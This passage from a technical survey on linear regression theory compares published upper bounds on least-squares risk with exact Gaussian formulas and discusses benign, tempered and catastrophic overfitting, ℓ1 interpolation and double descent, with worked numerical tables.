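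Wang and colleagues repeated their simulations with neural networks of one and five hidden layers, stopping training before an exact fit. The data still came from a linear rule with power-law features. As in ridge regression, the larger α gave a worse trade-off between training error and test error. They then fitted two real datasets with kernel ridge regression, using kernels derived from neural networks. On both datasets, the kernel whose eigenvalues decayed fastest had the worst trade-off, especially near zero training error. The theorems do not cover trained networks, so the neural network experiment shows only a similar pattern. The kernel experiment is closer to the theory because kernel ridge regression is linear in its features.

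## Upper bounds for ordinary least squares compared with its exact risk

Upper bounds on the risk of OLS cover cases that the exact formulas do not, but they can be very loose. With Gaussian features the exact risk is known, so we can measure how loose they are. Some bounds match it in the proportional limit, and others exceed it by a factor of more than 100,000.

### Bounds through the smallest eigenvalue

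At the training points, the excess risk of OLS averages σ²p/n over the noise, whatever the features are. To extend this to new points, let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of the whitened sample covariance Σ̃. An error vector u in whitened coordinates has excess risk u'Σ̃u at the training points and |u|² at new points. The first is at least λ_min|u|², so

E[excess risk | X] ≤ σ²p/(nλ_min).

This holds for any X of full rank. For independent features, λ_min tends to (1 − √γ)² in the proportional limit, so the bound tends to σ²γ/(1 − √γ)². In *Optimistic Rates*, Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021) point out that this argument gives the right rate when p is small but does not give the limit σ²γ/(1 − γ). The bound is too large by a factor of (1 + √γ)/(1 − √γ). With σ² = 1, the values are as follows.

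| γ | Exact limit | Smallest-eigenvalue bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0123 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.83 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 342 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 39,400 | 398 |

The exact variance uses the mean of the inverse eigenvalues, while the bound uses the largest. At γ = 0.5 the mean is 2 and the largest is about 11.7. Near the threshold the exact risk grows like 1/(1 − γ) and the bound like 4/(1 − γ)², so the bound peaks in the right place but grows too fast.

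Above the threshold, the same argument bounds the variance by σ²/(√γ − 1)². This bound exceeds the exact variance by the same factor at γ as at 1/γ, so the factor is 5.8 at γ = 2, as it is at γ = 1/2.

For a given X below the threshold, the bound is at most p times the exact variance, because 1/λ_min is one of the p terms in the exact sum. The bound therefore has the same power-law tail as the risk, and with Gaussian features its expectation is infinite in the same cases. But for a typical Gaussian sample with n = p = 100, the bound is about 34,000σ², while the risk is several hundred σ².

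### A gradient descent bound with a double descent shape

Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, prove a bound for gradient descent that runs for T steps of size α from a starting point w₀. Let λ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂. If every feature vector has length one, then with probability at least 1 − e^{−x} over the features, the excess risk averaged over the noise is at most the sum of three terms:

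- (1 − αλ)^{2T}·|β − w₀|², for signal that gradient descent has not yet learned,
- 4σ²/(nλ²), for noise that it has fitted,
- (12/√n)(√(ln p) + √x)(|w₀|² + 2|β|² + σ²·(sum of 1/λₖ over the nonzero eigenvalues)), for the difference between Σ̂ and Σ.

As p grows, λ falls almost to zero at p = n and then rises again, so the bound has a double descent shape, but its values are far from the risk. The table uses n = 100, σ² = 1 and x = 3, with β and w₀ set to zero so that only the noise terms remain. It uses the limiting eigenvalues for isotropic features rescaled to length one, and doubles the bound because Kuzborskij and colleagues define the loss as half the squared error.

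| Parameters p | Gradient descent bound | Exact, Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72,000 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 94 million | 10 |
| 110 | 170 million | 11.1 |
| 200 | 300,000 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 120,000 | 0.11 |

More data does not tighten the bound if γ stays fixed. When every feature vector has length one, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ add up to one. If Σ̂ has rank r, then λ is at most 1/r and 1/λ² is at least r². In the proportional limit, the second term therefore grows like n, and the third grows even faster. Kuzborskij and colleagues suggest that the bound is informative when λ is at least of order r, but this is impossible for unit-length feature vectors when r > 1.

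They also prove a lower bound on λ at finite n and p, using constants from general random matrix theory. For features whose projections are close to Gaussian, this bound is positive only if n exceeds roughly 114p or p exceeds roughly 114n, so it gives no information about the region around the peak.

An earlier version of the paper by Kuzborskij and colleagues bounds the expected risk instead, with a noise term of (4σ²/n)·E[1/λ²]. For features spread uniformly over a sphere, this term is infinite whenever p and n differ by at most three, whereas the true expected risk is infinite only when they differ by at most one.

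Kuzborskij and colleagues conclude in both versions that optimisation alone causes double descent when there is no noise, because only the first term then has a peak. However, for isotropic Gaussian features with |β − w₀| held fixed, the risk has no such peak. The expected noiseless risk after T steps is proportional to the average of (1 − αu)^{2T} over all p eigenvalues u of Σ̂, including the zeros. By Jensen's inequality, this average never falls as p grows. The bound peaks because it treats the whole signal as lying in the direction that gradient descent learns most slowly. Their simulation with n = 20 did show a noiseless peak, but its setting was inspired by the weak-features model of Belkin and colleagues. Omitted features act as noise in that model, which may explain the peak.

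The smallest eigenvalue may still be a useful diagnostic for neural networks. Kuzborskij and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST. The smallest eigenvalue of the hidden features' covariance dipped at a width of about 1,000, near the peak in test error, and the dip persisted throughout training. On MNIST, a network with three hidden layers had a deeper dip and a larger rise in test error.

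### Bounds on the expected risk without Gaussian features

To bound the expected risk for features that are not Gaussian, Mourtada uses a small-ball condition. For whitened features x̃, it requires constants C ≥ 1 and α between 0 and 1 such that

P(|θ'x̃| ≤ t) ≤ (Ct)^α

for every unit vector θ and every t > 0. The condition limits how much probability can lie close to any hyperplane through the origin. Gaussian features satisfy it with C = α = 1, and so do independent features that are uniform on an interval. More generally, independent features with bounded densities satisfy it with α = 1. Discrete features fail, because some hyperplane always has positive probability.

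Under this condition alone, Mourtada proves

E[excess risk] ≤ 2C'σ²p/n, where C' = 3C⁴e^{1+9/α}.

The rate p/n is right, but for Gaussian features the constant 2C' is 6e¹⁰, or about 132,000. A refined bound also assumes that the average of |x̃|⁴ is at most κp² for some constant κ, which keeps the feature vectors from varying too much in length. It is

E[excess risk] ≤ (σ²p/n)(1 + 8C'κp/n).

The leading constant is now 1, the best possible. For Gaussian features, κ is 1 + 2/p, so the bound's second-order coefficient is over 500,000, while the true coefficient is close to 1. The table compares both bounds with the exact risk for p = 50 and σ² = 1.

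| Samples n | Exact | Simple bound | Refined bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.201 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.0101 | 1,320 | 55 |
| 500,000 | 0.000100 | 13.2 | 0.0056 |
| 50,000,000 | 0.00000100 | 0.132 | 0.00000155 |

With Gaussian features, the refined bound comes within a factor of two of the exact risk only when there are more than about half a million samples per parameter.

Both proofs require n ≥ 6p/α and n ≥ 12/α, and the refined one also requires n ≥ (12/α)·ln(12/α). As printed, the refined theorem requires n to reach only the smaller of two sample sizes, but its proof needs n to reach both. Since α ≤ 1, neither bound covers models with more than n/6 parameters, so neither applies near p = n.

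The large constant comes from controlling extremely small eigenvalues. For any positive number a, 1/a + a − 2 = (a − 1)²/a. Summing this over the eigenvalues of Σ̃, which average 1 in expectation, gives

E[Tr(Σ̃⁻¹)] − p ≤ E[max(1, 1/λ_min)·Tr((Σ̃ − I)²)].

The expected value of the trace on the right is at most κp²/n, which is the right order. Hölder's inequality then separates the trace from the factor with λ_min, and the proof bounds a high moment of that factor using

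P(λ_min ≤ t) ≤ (C't)^{αn/6}.

For Gaussian features, C' is about 66,000, so this inequality is informative only for t below 1/66,000. At p = n/6, a typical value of 1/λ_min is about 2.9, but the proof has to use C' instead.

This inequality still improves on earlier ones because its right-hand side goes to zero as t does. The usual method checks a finite grid of directions θ and extends the result to the directions in between, which requires control of the largest eigenvalue and hence features with light tails. Mourtada instead uses a PAC-Bayesian method, which averages over a small neighbourhood of each direction and also works with heavy tails.

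### Bounds that hold with high probability

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011) bound the risk of OLS with high probability in *Random design analysis of ridge regression*. They assume that the whitened feature vector is never longer than ρ√p, that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and that any error from a wrong linear model is bounded.

A simplified version of such an argument, for Gaussian noise and a correct linear model, has two steps. At the training points, the excess risk is at most σ²(p + 2√(pt) + 2t)/n with probability at least 1 − e^{−t}. A matrix Chernoff inequality, which extends the standard tail bounds for sums of numbers to the eigenvalues of sums of matrices, then gives

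P(λ_min ≤ 1 − δ) ≤ p·exp(−(n/(ρ²p))·(δ + (1 − δ)·ln(1 − δ))).

Dividing the first bound by the lower limit on λ_min bounds the risk at new points. For p = 50, n = 1,000 and features spread uniformly over a sphere (ρ = 1), this guarantees a risk below 0.32σ² with 95% probability. For Gaussian features and noise, the risk is below about 0.07σ² in 95% of samples. Most of the gap comes from the eigenvalue step, which guarantees only that λ_min is at least 0.27, although it is typically about 0.60. When n is below about 345, this argument gives no 95% guarantee.

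The eigenvalue inequality also cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence, because its right-hand side tends to p·exp(−n/(ρ²p)) rather than zero as δ approaches 1. The theorem of Hsu and co-authors is similarly limited, since it covers failure probabilities e^{−t} only for t up to order n/p. They note that an earlier PAC-Bayesian bound, which made weaker assumptions, did not cover failure probabilities below 1/n.

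Oliveira (2013), in *The lower tail of random quadratic forms*, needs much weaker conditions. He controls λ_min assuming only that the fourth moments of the projections θ'x are bounded relative to their variances, and derives an almost optimal bound for OLS that does not require a correct linear model. Such weak conditions are enough because λ_min is the minimum over θ of an average of squares, and an unusually large square can only raise an average. As Mourtada describes them, bounds of this kind have the form

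P(λ_min ≤ t) ≤ exp(−cn(1 − C√(p/n) − t)²),

where c and C are constants that depend on the feature distribution. Even at t = 0, the right-hand side is positive.

Such bounds therefore cannot be averaged into a bound on the expected risk. Any bound on the expected risk needs stronger assumptions, because both theorems cover independent features that are 1 or −1 with equal probability, for which the minimax risk is infinite. The theorems cover these features because the feature vectors have length exactly √p and their projections have bounded fourth moments.

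A classical way around this is to clip the predictions. If the true regression function lies between −L and L, clipping OLS predictions to that range means that even the worst sample costs at most 4L². A bound that Mourtada quotes then limits the expected error of the clipped predictor, measured against the true regression function, to

8·(error of the best linear predictor) + C·max(σ², L²)·p(ln n + 1)/n.

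The factor 8 has little effect when the linear model is nearly correct. Otherwise, the bound does not show that the clipped predictor approaches the best linear predictor as n grows.

### Optimistic rates

An optimistic rate is a bound on test error that becomes tighter as the training error falls. An earlier general version had a hidden factor of 200,000·log³n, which is over 100 million at n = 4,096. For Gaussian features and noise, Zhou and colleagues reduce this factor to 1 in the limit. They prove that, with high probability, every coefficient vector b satisfies

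√(error on new data) ≤ √(training error) + F(b)/√n

up to a factor that tends to 1. Here F(b) is any function that, with high probability, is at least (b − β)'x₀ for every b at once, where x₀ is a new feature vector. The proof uses Gordon's theorem, which replaces a problem about a Gaussian matrix with a simpler one about two Gaussian vectors.

Let R be the excess risk of b. A whitened Gaussian vector has length close to √p, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality F(b) can be about √(pR). The bound becomes

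√(σ² + R) ≤ √(training error) + √(γR).

The training error of OLS is close to σ²(1 − γ). Inserting this value, squaring both sides and collecting terms gives

(√((1 − γ)R) − σ√γ)² ≤ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so R equals σ²γ/(1 − γ), and the test error is σ²/(1 − γ). The upper bound therefore recovers the exact limit, and it also gives a matching lower bound without a separate proof.

The calculation works because OLS has the smallest possible training error. By the inequality above, a predictor with excess risk R has a root training error of at least √(σ² + R) − √(γR). This bound reaches its minimum, σ√(1 − γ), only at R = σ²γ/(1 − γ). If the training error is slightly larger, the excess risk can vary much more. At γ = 0.5, OLS has an excess risk of σ², but the inequality allows anything between about 0.75σ² and 1.31σ² for a predictor whose training error is 1% above the minimum.

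Because of this sensitivity, the error in the bound shrinks only like n^{−1/4}, while the risk of OLS stays within order n^{−1/2} of its limit. Zhou and colleagues show that no bound based only on training error can do better. Some predictors have a training error within order σ²/√n of the minimum, a gap that can be smaller than the random variation in the minimum itself, but a test error that is worse by order σ²/n^{1/4}. They prove a separate bound for OLS with the faster n^{−1/2} rate.

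The guaranteed constants are also looser than the limit. The theorem multiplies the squared bound by up to 1 + 14√(ln(12/δ)/n), where δ is part of the failure probability. For δ = 0.05, this factor can be as large as 1.51 at n = 4,096, and bringing it below 1.01 requires more than 10 million samples.

### Optimistic rates past the threshold

When p exceeds n, the same theorem covers exact fits. For isotropic features, Zhou and colleagues show that the test error of any exact fit b is close to

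σ² + |b|² + (1 − 2/γ)r²,

with a possible deviation of at most

2r·√((1 − 1/γ)(|b|² − r²/γ) − σ²/γ).

The shortest exact fit has squared length close to r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), and its deviation is zero. The formula then gives an excess risk of r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1), again the exact limit. Slightly longer fits can have a noticeably different excess risk, as they can below the threshold. At γ = 2, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, an exact fit with squared length 1% above the minimum can have an excess risk between about 2.5 and 3.5, compared with 3 for the shortest fit.

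Zhou and colleagues tested the bounds in simulations with n = 4,096, r² = 4 and σ² = 0.5, averaging 30 trials at each value of γ. They compared the measured test error with two bounds. One uses only the training error and the length of the coefficients:

(√(training error) + |b|√γ)².

The other is the sharper bound derived above, which also uses the geometry of the problem. They report that this bound is much closer to the true error around the peak. The limiting formulas give the following test errors for this setting, including the irreducible noise of 0.5.

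| γ | Exact and sharper bound | Bound from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 8.94 |
| 1.1 | 5.86 | 9.50 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 4.16 | 4.56 |

Past the threshold, the bound from length alone is too large by exactly r²/γ, because it does not account for the fitted coefficients pointing partly towards β. This omission matters less as γ grows and the fit recovers less of the signal.

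### Single samples, other features and wrong models

When the features and noise are Gaussian, the excess risk of OLS fitted to one training sample is distributed as σ²A/B, where A and B are independent chi-square variables with p and n − p + 1 degrees of freedom. This gives exact probability guarantees for a single sample, so even these do not need an upper bound. At n = 100 and p = 50, the 95th percentile of the excess risk is about 1.56σ². At p = n = 100, it is about 25,000σ², although the mean is infinite.

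Zhou and colleagues derive the variance of this realised risk. It is n − p times the variance of the risk averaged over the noise. At n = 100 and p = 50, the standard deviation is 0.30σ², compared with 0.04σ² after averaging. Most of the variation between datasets therefore comes from the noise, not the features.

For other features, there is usually no such distribution, and the main alternative is high-probability bounds like those of Hsu and co-authors or Oliveira. For the expected risk, Mourtada describes his upper bounds as the first for OLS with non-Gaussian random features. His refined upper bound and his lower bound together imply that the expected risk is σ²p/n to first order for every feature distribution that meets the refined bound's conditions. Heavy-tailed distributions can fail these conditions. For example, the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which Rosset and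 Tibshirani used in their simulation, has an infinite fourth moment, so only the simple bound could apply to it.

Upper bounds are most useful when the true relation is not linear. Suppose a single feature x is standard normal and y = x² − 1, with no noise. The best linear predictor is zero, and its error has variance 2. If this error were independent noise, OLS would have an excess risk of about 2/n. The actual value is about 10/n, because the linear model is most wrong when |x| is large, and those points also have the most influence on the fit.

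Mourtada's bound for wrong models accounts for this. Its first term is

(1/n)·E[(y − β'x)²·|x̃|²],

where β is the best linear predictor. It weights each squared error by the squared length of the whitened feature vector, and in the example it gives the correct 10/n. The second term is of order (p/n)^{3/2}, so the first term dominates once n is large enough. But even for Gaussian features with constant noise, the second term's constant is over 10¹², and it falls below the first only with more than 10²⁴ samples per parameter. In practice, the first term is useful as an approximation, while the full bound is far too loose to guarantee anything at realistic sample sizes.

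## Upper bounds for interpolation when features differ in variance

With isotropic features, a very large model fits noise almost harmlessly but loses nearly all of the signal. If the features differ in variance, the minimum-norm fit can avoid this loss by capturing the signal in a few high-variance directions and spreading the noise over a very large number of low-variance ones. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this succeeds. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk of an exact fit to noisy data tends to zero as n grows.

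### Two effective ranks

Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of the features along its eigenvectors. After setting aside the k strongest directions, Bartlett and colleagues describe the rest by two effective ranks:

- r_k = (sum of vᵢ over i > k)/v_{k+1},
- R_k = (sum of vᵢ over i > k)²/(sum of vᵢ² over i > k).

Both ranks are ways of counting directions. They equal q when the rest consists of q directions with equal variance, and are less than q when the variances differ. R_k always lies between r_k and r_k².

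The number of strong directions, k*, is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ Kn, where K > 1 is a constant. Write R for R_k at k = k*. For features that are linear combinations of independent variables with sub-Gaussian tails, and for Gaussian noise, the variance is of order

σ²(k*/n + n/R).

If k* is below n/C₁, the expected excess risk is at least 1/C times this expression, and with probability at least 1 − δ the noise contributes at most C·ln(1/δ) times it. If k* is larger or no k qualifies, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/C. The upper bound also requires ln(1/δ) to be below n/C, so it does not bound the expected risk. The constants K, C and C₁ depend only on the tails of the features, but the theorem does not give their values.

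### An example with 100,010 features

Take n = 1,000, with 10 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001. For k below 10, r_k is 20 − k, far less than Kn. At k = 10 it jumps to 100,000. So k* = 10 if K is at most 100. R is also 100,000, and the variance before constants is

σ²(10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = 0.02σ².

If K were above 100, no k would qualify, because r_k only decreases after k = 10.

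OLS on the 10 strong features alone would have an expected excess risk of 0.0101σ². Using 100,000 more features to fit all the noise therefore raises the excess risk by only about 0.01σ².

### Why weak directions act like a ridge penalty

The minimum-norm fit is X'(XX')⁻¹y. Let vᵢ be the variance along direction i, and let zᵢ be the vector of n sample values along that direction, scaled to variance one. Then XX' is the sum of vᵢzᵢzᵢ' over all directions. Let A be the part of this sum from the low-variance directions, and let T be their total variance.

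Each diagonal entry of A is close to T, and the off-diagonal entries have mean zero. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if r_k is large enough compared with n, every eigenvalue of A is within a constant factor of T. In the example, T is 10, and with Gaussian features the eigenvalues of A lie between about 8.1 and 12.1.

Replacing A with T·I turns XX' into XₛXₛ' + T·I, where Xₛ contains only the strong features. This is the matrix in ridge regression on those features with penalty λ = T/n, which is 0.01 here. Kobak and colleagues found the same effect when they added many weak, irrelevant features.

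Direction i contributes σ²vᵢ²·zᵢ'(XX')⁻²zᵢ to the variance, and both parts of the variance follow from this expression. For a weak direction, |zᵢ|² is about n. Since XX' has no eigenvalue much below T, the contribution is at most about σ²nvᵢ²/T². Summing these bounds over the weak directions gives σ²n/R.

For a strong direction, let A₋ᵢ be XX' without the term for direction i. The Sherman–Morrison formula shows that the contribution is at most

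σ²·zᵢ'A₋ᵢ⁻²zᵢ/(zᵢ'A₋ᵢ⁻¹zᵢ)².

All but a few eigenvalues of A₋ᵢ are close to T, so each strong direction adds about σ²(n/T²)/(n/T)² = σ²/n to the excess risk, as much as a parameter adds in OLS with plenty of data. The k* strong directions together add about σ²k*/n.

Bartlett and colleagues show that the variance is at least of order σ²(k + 1)/n whenever r_k is below Kn. If r_k grows slowly, many directions must therefore count as strong. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) suggests that benign overfitting in classifiers requires a similar tail of weak directions.

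### The bias

Bartlett and colleagues bound the bias by a constant times |β|²v₁·√(r₀/n) when r₀ is below n and δ is not too small. Tsigler and Bartlett sharpen this in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*. Writing βᵢ for the coefficient along direction i, they bound the bias by a constant times

(sum of vᵢβᵢ² over i > k*) + (T/n)²·(sum of βᵢ²/vᵢ over i ≤ k*).

The first sum is the signal in the weak directions, which the fit loses almost entirely. The second comes from the hidden penalty T/n, which shrinks a strong coefficient by a fraction of about T/(nvᵢ). An explicit ridge penalty λ adds to T/n.

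If the signal in the example lies in the strong directions and has |β|² = 4, the new expression is 0.0004 and the older one is 0.57, both before multiplying by constants. With 100,010 isotropic features, the bias would be 3.96.

Tsigler and Bartlett also prove a lower bound on the bias, averaged over random signs of the coefficients. If the split comes at the first k for which r_k exceeds n, their upper and lower bounds, ignoring unspecified constants, differ by a factor of at most 4 for the bias and 9 for the variance.

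### What the constants hide near the threshold

For isotropic features, r₀ and R₀ both equal p. If p is at least Kn, then k* is zero and the variance is of order σ²n/p. For n = 100 and σ² = 1, σ²n/p compares with the exact Gaussian variance as follows.

| Parameters p | Order, n/p | Exact, n/(p − n − 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.98 | 100 | 102 |
| 110 | 0.91 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
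| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.111 | 1.11 |

The expression n/p has no peak. This is consistent with the theorem, because when p is between n and Kn, no k qualifies and only the lower bound σ²/C remains. The bounds describe the far end of the second descent and do not determine the height of the peak.

*A Finite Sample Analysis of Generalisation for Minimum Norm Interpolators* (Caron and Chrétien, 2020) proves a bound that grows as p falls towards n. For linear regression, the bound is of order σ²n/(√p − C√n)², with p rescaled by a constant. Its constants are unspecified, and it shows only that some exact fit has this accuracy, which may not be the minimum-norm fit.

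For Gaussian features, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives a bound with a leading constant close to 1. Apart from factors that tend to 1, the squared error on new data is at most

(σ + |β|·√(T/n))².

In the example with σ² = 1 and |β|² = 4, this bound is 1.44, which allows an excess risk of 0.44. The formulas for correlated features give an excess risk of about 0.02. A constant near 1 in front of the total error therefore does not guarantee a tight bound on the excess risk.

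### Formulas that hold in any dimension

Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, show that the earlier formulas (deterministic equivalents) for correlated features remain accurate when p is much larger than n or even infinite. The errors in these formulas are relative to the bias and variance, whereas the additive errors in the proportional-limit theorems can exceed the whole risk when the risk is small.

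In the example, the hidden penalty κ is exactly 0.01, the variance is 0.0200σ² and the bias is 0.0004. The estimate from the effective ranks was therefore almost exact, even without constant factors. For isotropic features the formula gives σ²n/(p − n), which reproduces the peak at p = n.

Cheng and Montanari also derive a simpler bound in terms of effective ranks, with explicit constants. It works well if the variances decrease gradually. But in the example they drop by a factor of 10,000 at the split and the bound is about 100σ², so the full formula is the more useful result.

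For exact fits in the proportional regime, away from p = n, the formulas have a proved relative error of at most order n^(−1/14) for the variance and n^(−1/28) for the bias. Even if the constant were 1, this bound would allow a 61% error in the variance at n = 1,000, and guaranteeing 1% accuracy would require 10²⁸ samples. Cheng and Montanari do not expect these exponents to be tight, and their simulations with Gaussian features agree closely with the formulas. With a fixed ridge penalty, the proved error rates are close to 1/n for the variance and 1/√n for the bias.

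These theorems require features that satisfy a strong concentration inequality, which excludes many kernels, and a signal that lies mostly in the high-variance directions. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, relax both conditions to allow any target function with finite variance and to cover standard kernels on the sphere. They also fitted handwritten digits from MNIST with three kernels and no ridge penalty, using up to 20,000 training images. Their formula for the test error closely matched the average over 50 repetitions, although the images do not obviously satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

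The newer work removes the unspecified constants from the predicted risk, but the error bounds still contain them. At realistic sample sizes, the evidence that the formulas for exact fits are accurate comes mainly from simulations.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by the limit of their excess risk as n grows with the data distribution fixed. Overfitting is benign if the limit is zero, tempered if it is positive and finite, and catastrophic if it is infinite. The paper gives an example of each for the minimum-norm fit with infinitely many features.

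| Class | Variance of direction i | Limiting excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1/(i·(ln i)^a), with a > 1 | 0 |
| Tempered | i^(−α), with α > 1 | (α − 1)σ² |
| Catastrophic | i^(−ln i) | infinite |

The tempered case is the power law for which Wang and colleagues found a total error of ασ² at full interpolation. Mallinar and colleagues start from a formula that physicists derived without a full proof, but Cheng and Montanari's theorems support the formula for light-tailed features.

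*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) reduces the classification to the limit of k/r_k as k grows, which is likewise zero, positive and finite, or infinite in the three classes. For a power law, r_k is about k/(α − 1), so the ratio tends to α − 1, which is also the limiting excess risk in units of σ². The number of strong directions k* then grows in proportion to n, so σ²k*/n does not tend to zero.

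The Laplace kernel on d-dimensional data has variances that decay like i^(−(d+1)/d), so the formula predicts an excess risk of σ²/d. The Gaussian kernel's variances decay almost exponentially, which makes overfitting catastrophic. Adding any fixed positive ridge penalty to XX', without multiplying it by n, makes both kernels benign. Mallinar and colleagues also found that neural networks trained to fit noisy image labels exactly were tempered, while networks whose training was stopped early were close to benign.

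### How narrow the benign conditions are

Bartlett and colleagues require r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all to tend to zero. Isotropic features with p > n fail the first condition because r₀ = p. For a fixed distribution with infinitely many features and variances i^(−α)(ln(i + 1))^(−a), only α = 1 with a > 1 satisfies all three conditions. A smaller α makes the total variance infinite, and a larger α leaves too few low-variance directions with similar variances.

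Even then, the variance falls very slowly. Without a penalty, Cheng and Montanari's formula gives about (a − 1)σ²/ln n. With a = 2, that is 0.14σ² at n = 1,000, and reaching 0.02σ² takes about 5 × 10²¹ samples.

Bartlett and colleagues reply that infinite dimension is the unusual case. If p is finite and grows faster than n, many slowly decaying or constant tails are benign. For example, the main variances can decay exponentially, as long as each of the p directions also has a small extra variance. The total extra variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small in n.

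Li, Su and Sejdinovic (2021), in *Benign Overfitting and Noisy Features*, suggest that such a tail could come from noise in the features, either measurement error or noise that the user adds deliberately. This noise gives every feature some extra variance and acts as a hidden regulariser. They show that overfitting is benign if the noise shrinks at a suitable rate as the number of features grows.

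Mallinar and colleagues object that in practice the distribution is usually fixed while n grows. They know of no standard kernel in fixed dimension that is benign without a ridge penalty. The example with 100,010 features shows why this matters. The table keeps its distribution fixed and changes only n, using the formula for n < p and the exact Gaussian expectation for n ≥ p.

| Samples n | Variance, in units of σ² |
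|---|---|
| 100 | 0.089 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.112 |
| 50,000 | 1.00 |
| 100,010 | infinite |
| 1,000,000 | 0.111 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.010 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples makes the variance more than five times as large, because an exact fit must absorb more noise in the same directions in which the features vary little. Many distributions do allow a nearly harmless exact fit at a particular sample size, as defenders of interpolation argue, but for a fixed distribution the fit can become harmful as data accumulates. A small ridge penalty would protect against this.

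### Interpolation with a different norm

Basis pursuit minimises the sum of absolute coefficients (the ℓ1 norm). It uses at most n nonzero coefficients, so it cannot spread noise over all the weak directions. In *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?*, Su, Li and Liu (2026) study it as the end point of a boosting algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the coefficient of the feature most correlated with the remaining error. For isotropic Gaussian features and responses that are pure noise, they prove that the excess risk is of order σ²/log(p/n) as p/n tends to infinity.

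In the limit, each coefficient behaves like a Gaussian draw with variance (σ² + R₁)/n, where R₁ is the excess risk. The fit sets a draw to zero if it is less than t standard deviations from zero and otherwise shrinks it by t standard deviations. An exact fit needs about n nonzero coefficients, so t must satisfy

p·P(|G| > t) = n

for a standard Gaussian G. This makes t about √(2·ln(p/n)). The surviving draws exceed the threshold by roughly 1/t standard deviations, and n of them together give an excess risk of about 2σ²/t², or σ²/ln(p/n). The leading constant of 1 agrees with the upper bound in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data* (2021).

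Solving these equations numerically gives the following excess risks for pure noise, in units of σ².

| p/n | Smallest Euclidean norm | Smallest ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |

Reducing the excess risk to 0.01σ² takes about 101 parameters per sample with the Euclidean norm and about e¹⁰⁰ with the ℓ1 norm. Su and colleagues prove the same logarithmic rate for a few strong directions with an equal-variance tail, a structure well suited to the minimum-norm fit. When p/n is fixed, the ℓ1 norm's risk stays of order σ². They present this as a failure of the ℓ1 norm, but the Euclidean norm has the same limitation, since its variance is then σ²/(γ − 1). The two norms differ in how fast the risk falls as p/n grows.

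The ℓ1 norm can still be better when the signal is sparse. With n = 1,000, p = 100,000, isotropic features, σ² = 1 and a single nonzero coefficient of 2, the minimum-ℓ2-norm fit has an excess risk of about 3.97, close to the null risk of 4. The thresholding calculation gives about 0.24 for basis pursuit, which adds more error by fitting noise but keeps most of the signal.

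## Double descent measured in simulations and real data

With a few hundred samples, simulated risks already follow the limiting curves closely. Hastie and colleagues ran minimum-norm least squares with n = 200 and plotted the results over their theoretical curves. The match is close because, by the exact Gaussian formula, the expected variance at n = 200 is 1% above its limit at p = 100 and 5% above it at p = 180.

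The error peaks at p = n, but where it is lowest depends on the data. With isotropic features and no relevant features omitted, the lowest risk always lies before the peak. Hastie and colleagues plot a case with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 in which the model omits a share (1 + γ)^−1.5 of the signal, where γ = p/n. The limiting formulas give a lowest risk of 4.93σ² before the peak and 4.33σ² after it, at γ ≈ 3.5. In the same case, ridge regression with the best penalty has its lowest risk near p = n, where the unpenalised risk peaks.

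### Adding samples instead of parameters

Most plots of double descent fix n and vary p. Nakkiran's note *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) fixes p at 1,000 isotropic Gaussian features and varies n, with σ = 0.1 and 50 trials per sample size. As n grows, the test error of the minimum-norm estimator falls, rises to a peak at n = 1,000, and then falls again. For r² = 1, the exact formulas give the following values.

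| Samples n | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.510 |
| 900 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.191 |
| 950 | 0.050 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| 990 | 0.010 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 999 to 1,001 | at most 0.001 | infinite | infinite |
| 1,050 | 0 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Each new sample lowers the bias by r²/p. It also raises the variance, because it leaves the other samples one fewer dimension in which to differ. In the proportional limit, the rise in variance exceeds the drop in bias when n/p is between 1 − σ/r and 1, which here means between 900 and 1,000 samples. Discarding 90 of 990 samples would cut the expected risk from 1.11 to 0.19. Adding samples to the remaining 900 would not reduce the risk further until there were at least 1,054 in total. If the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 or less, every additional sample up to the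 threshold raises the expected risk.

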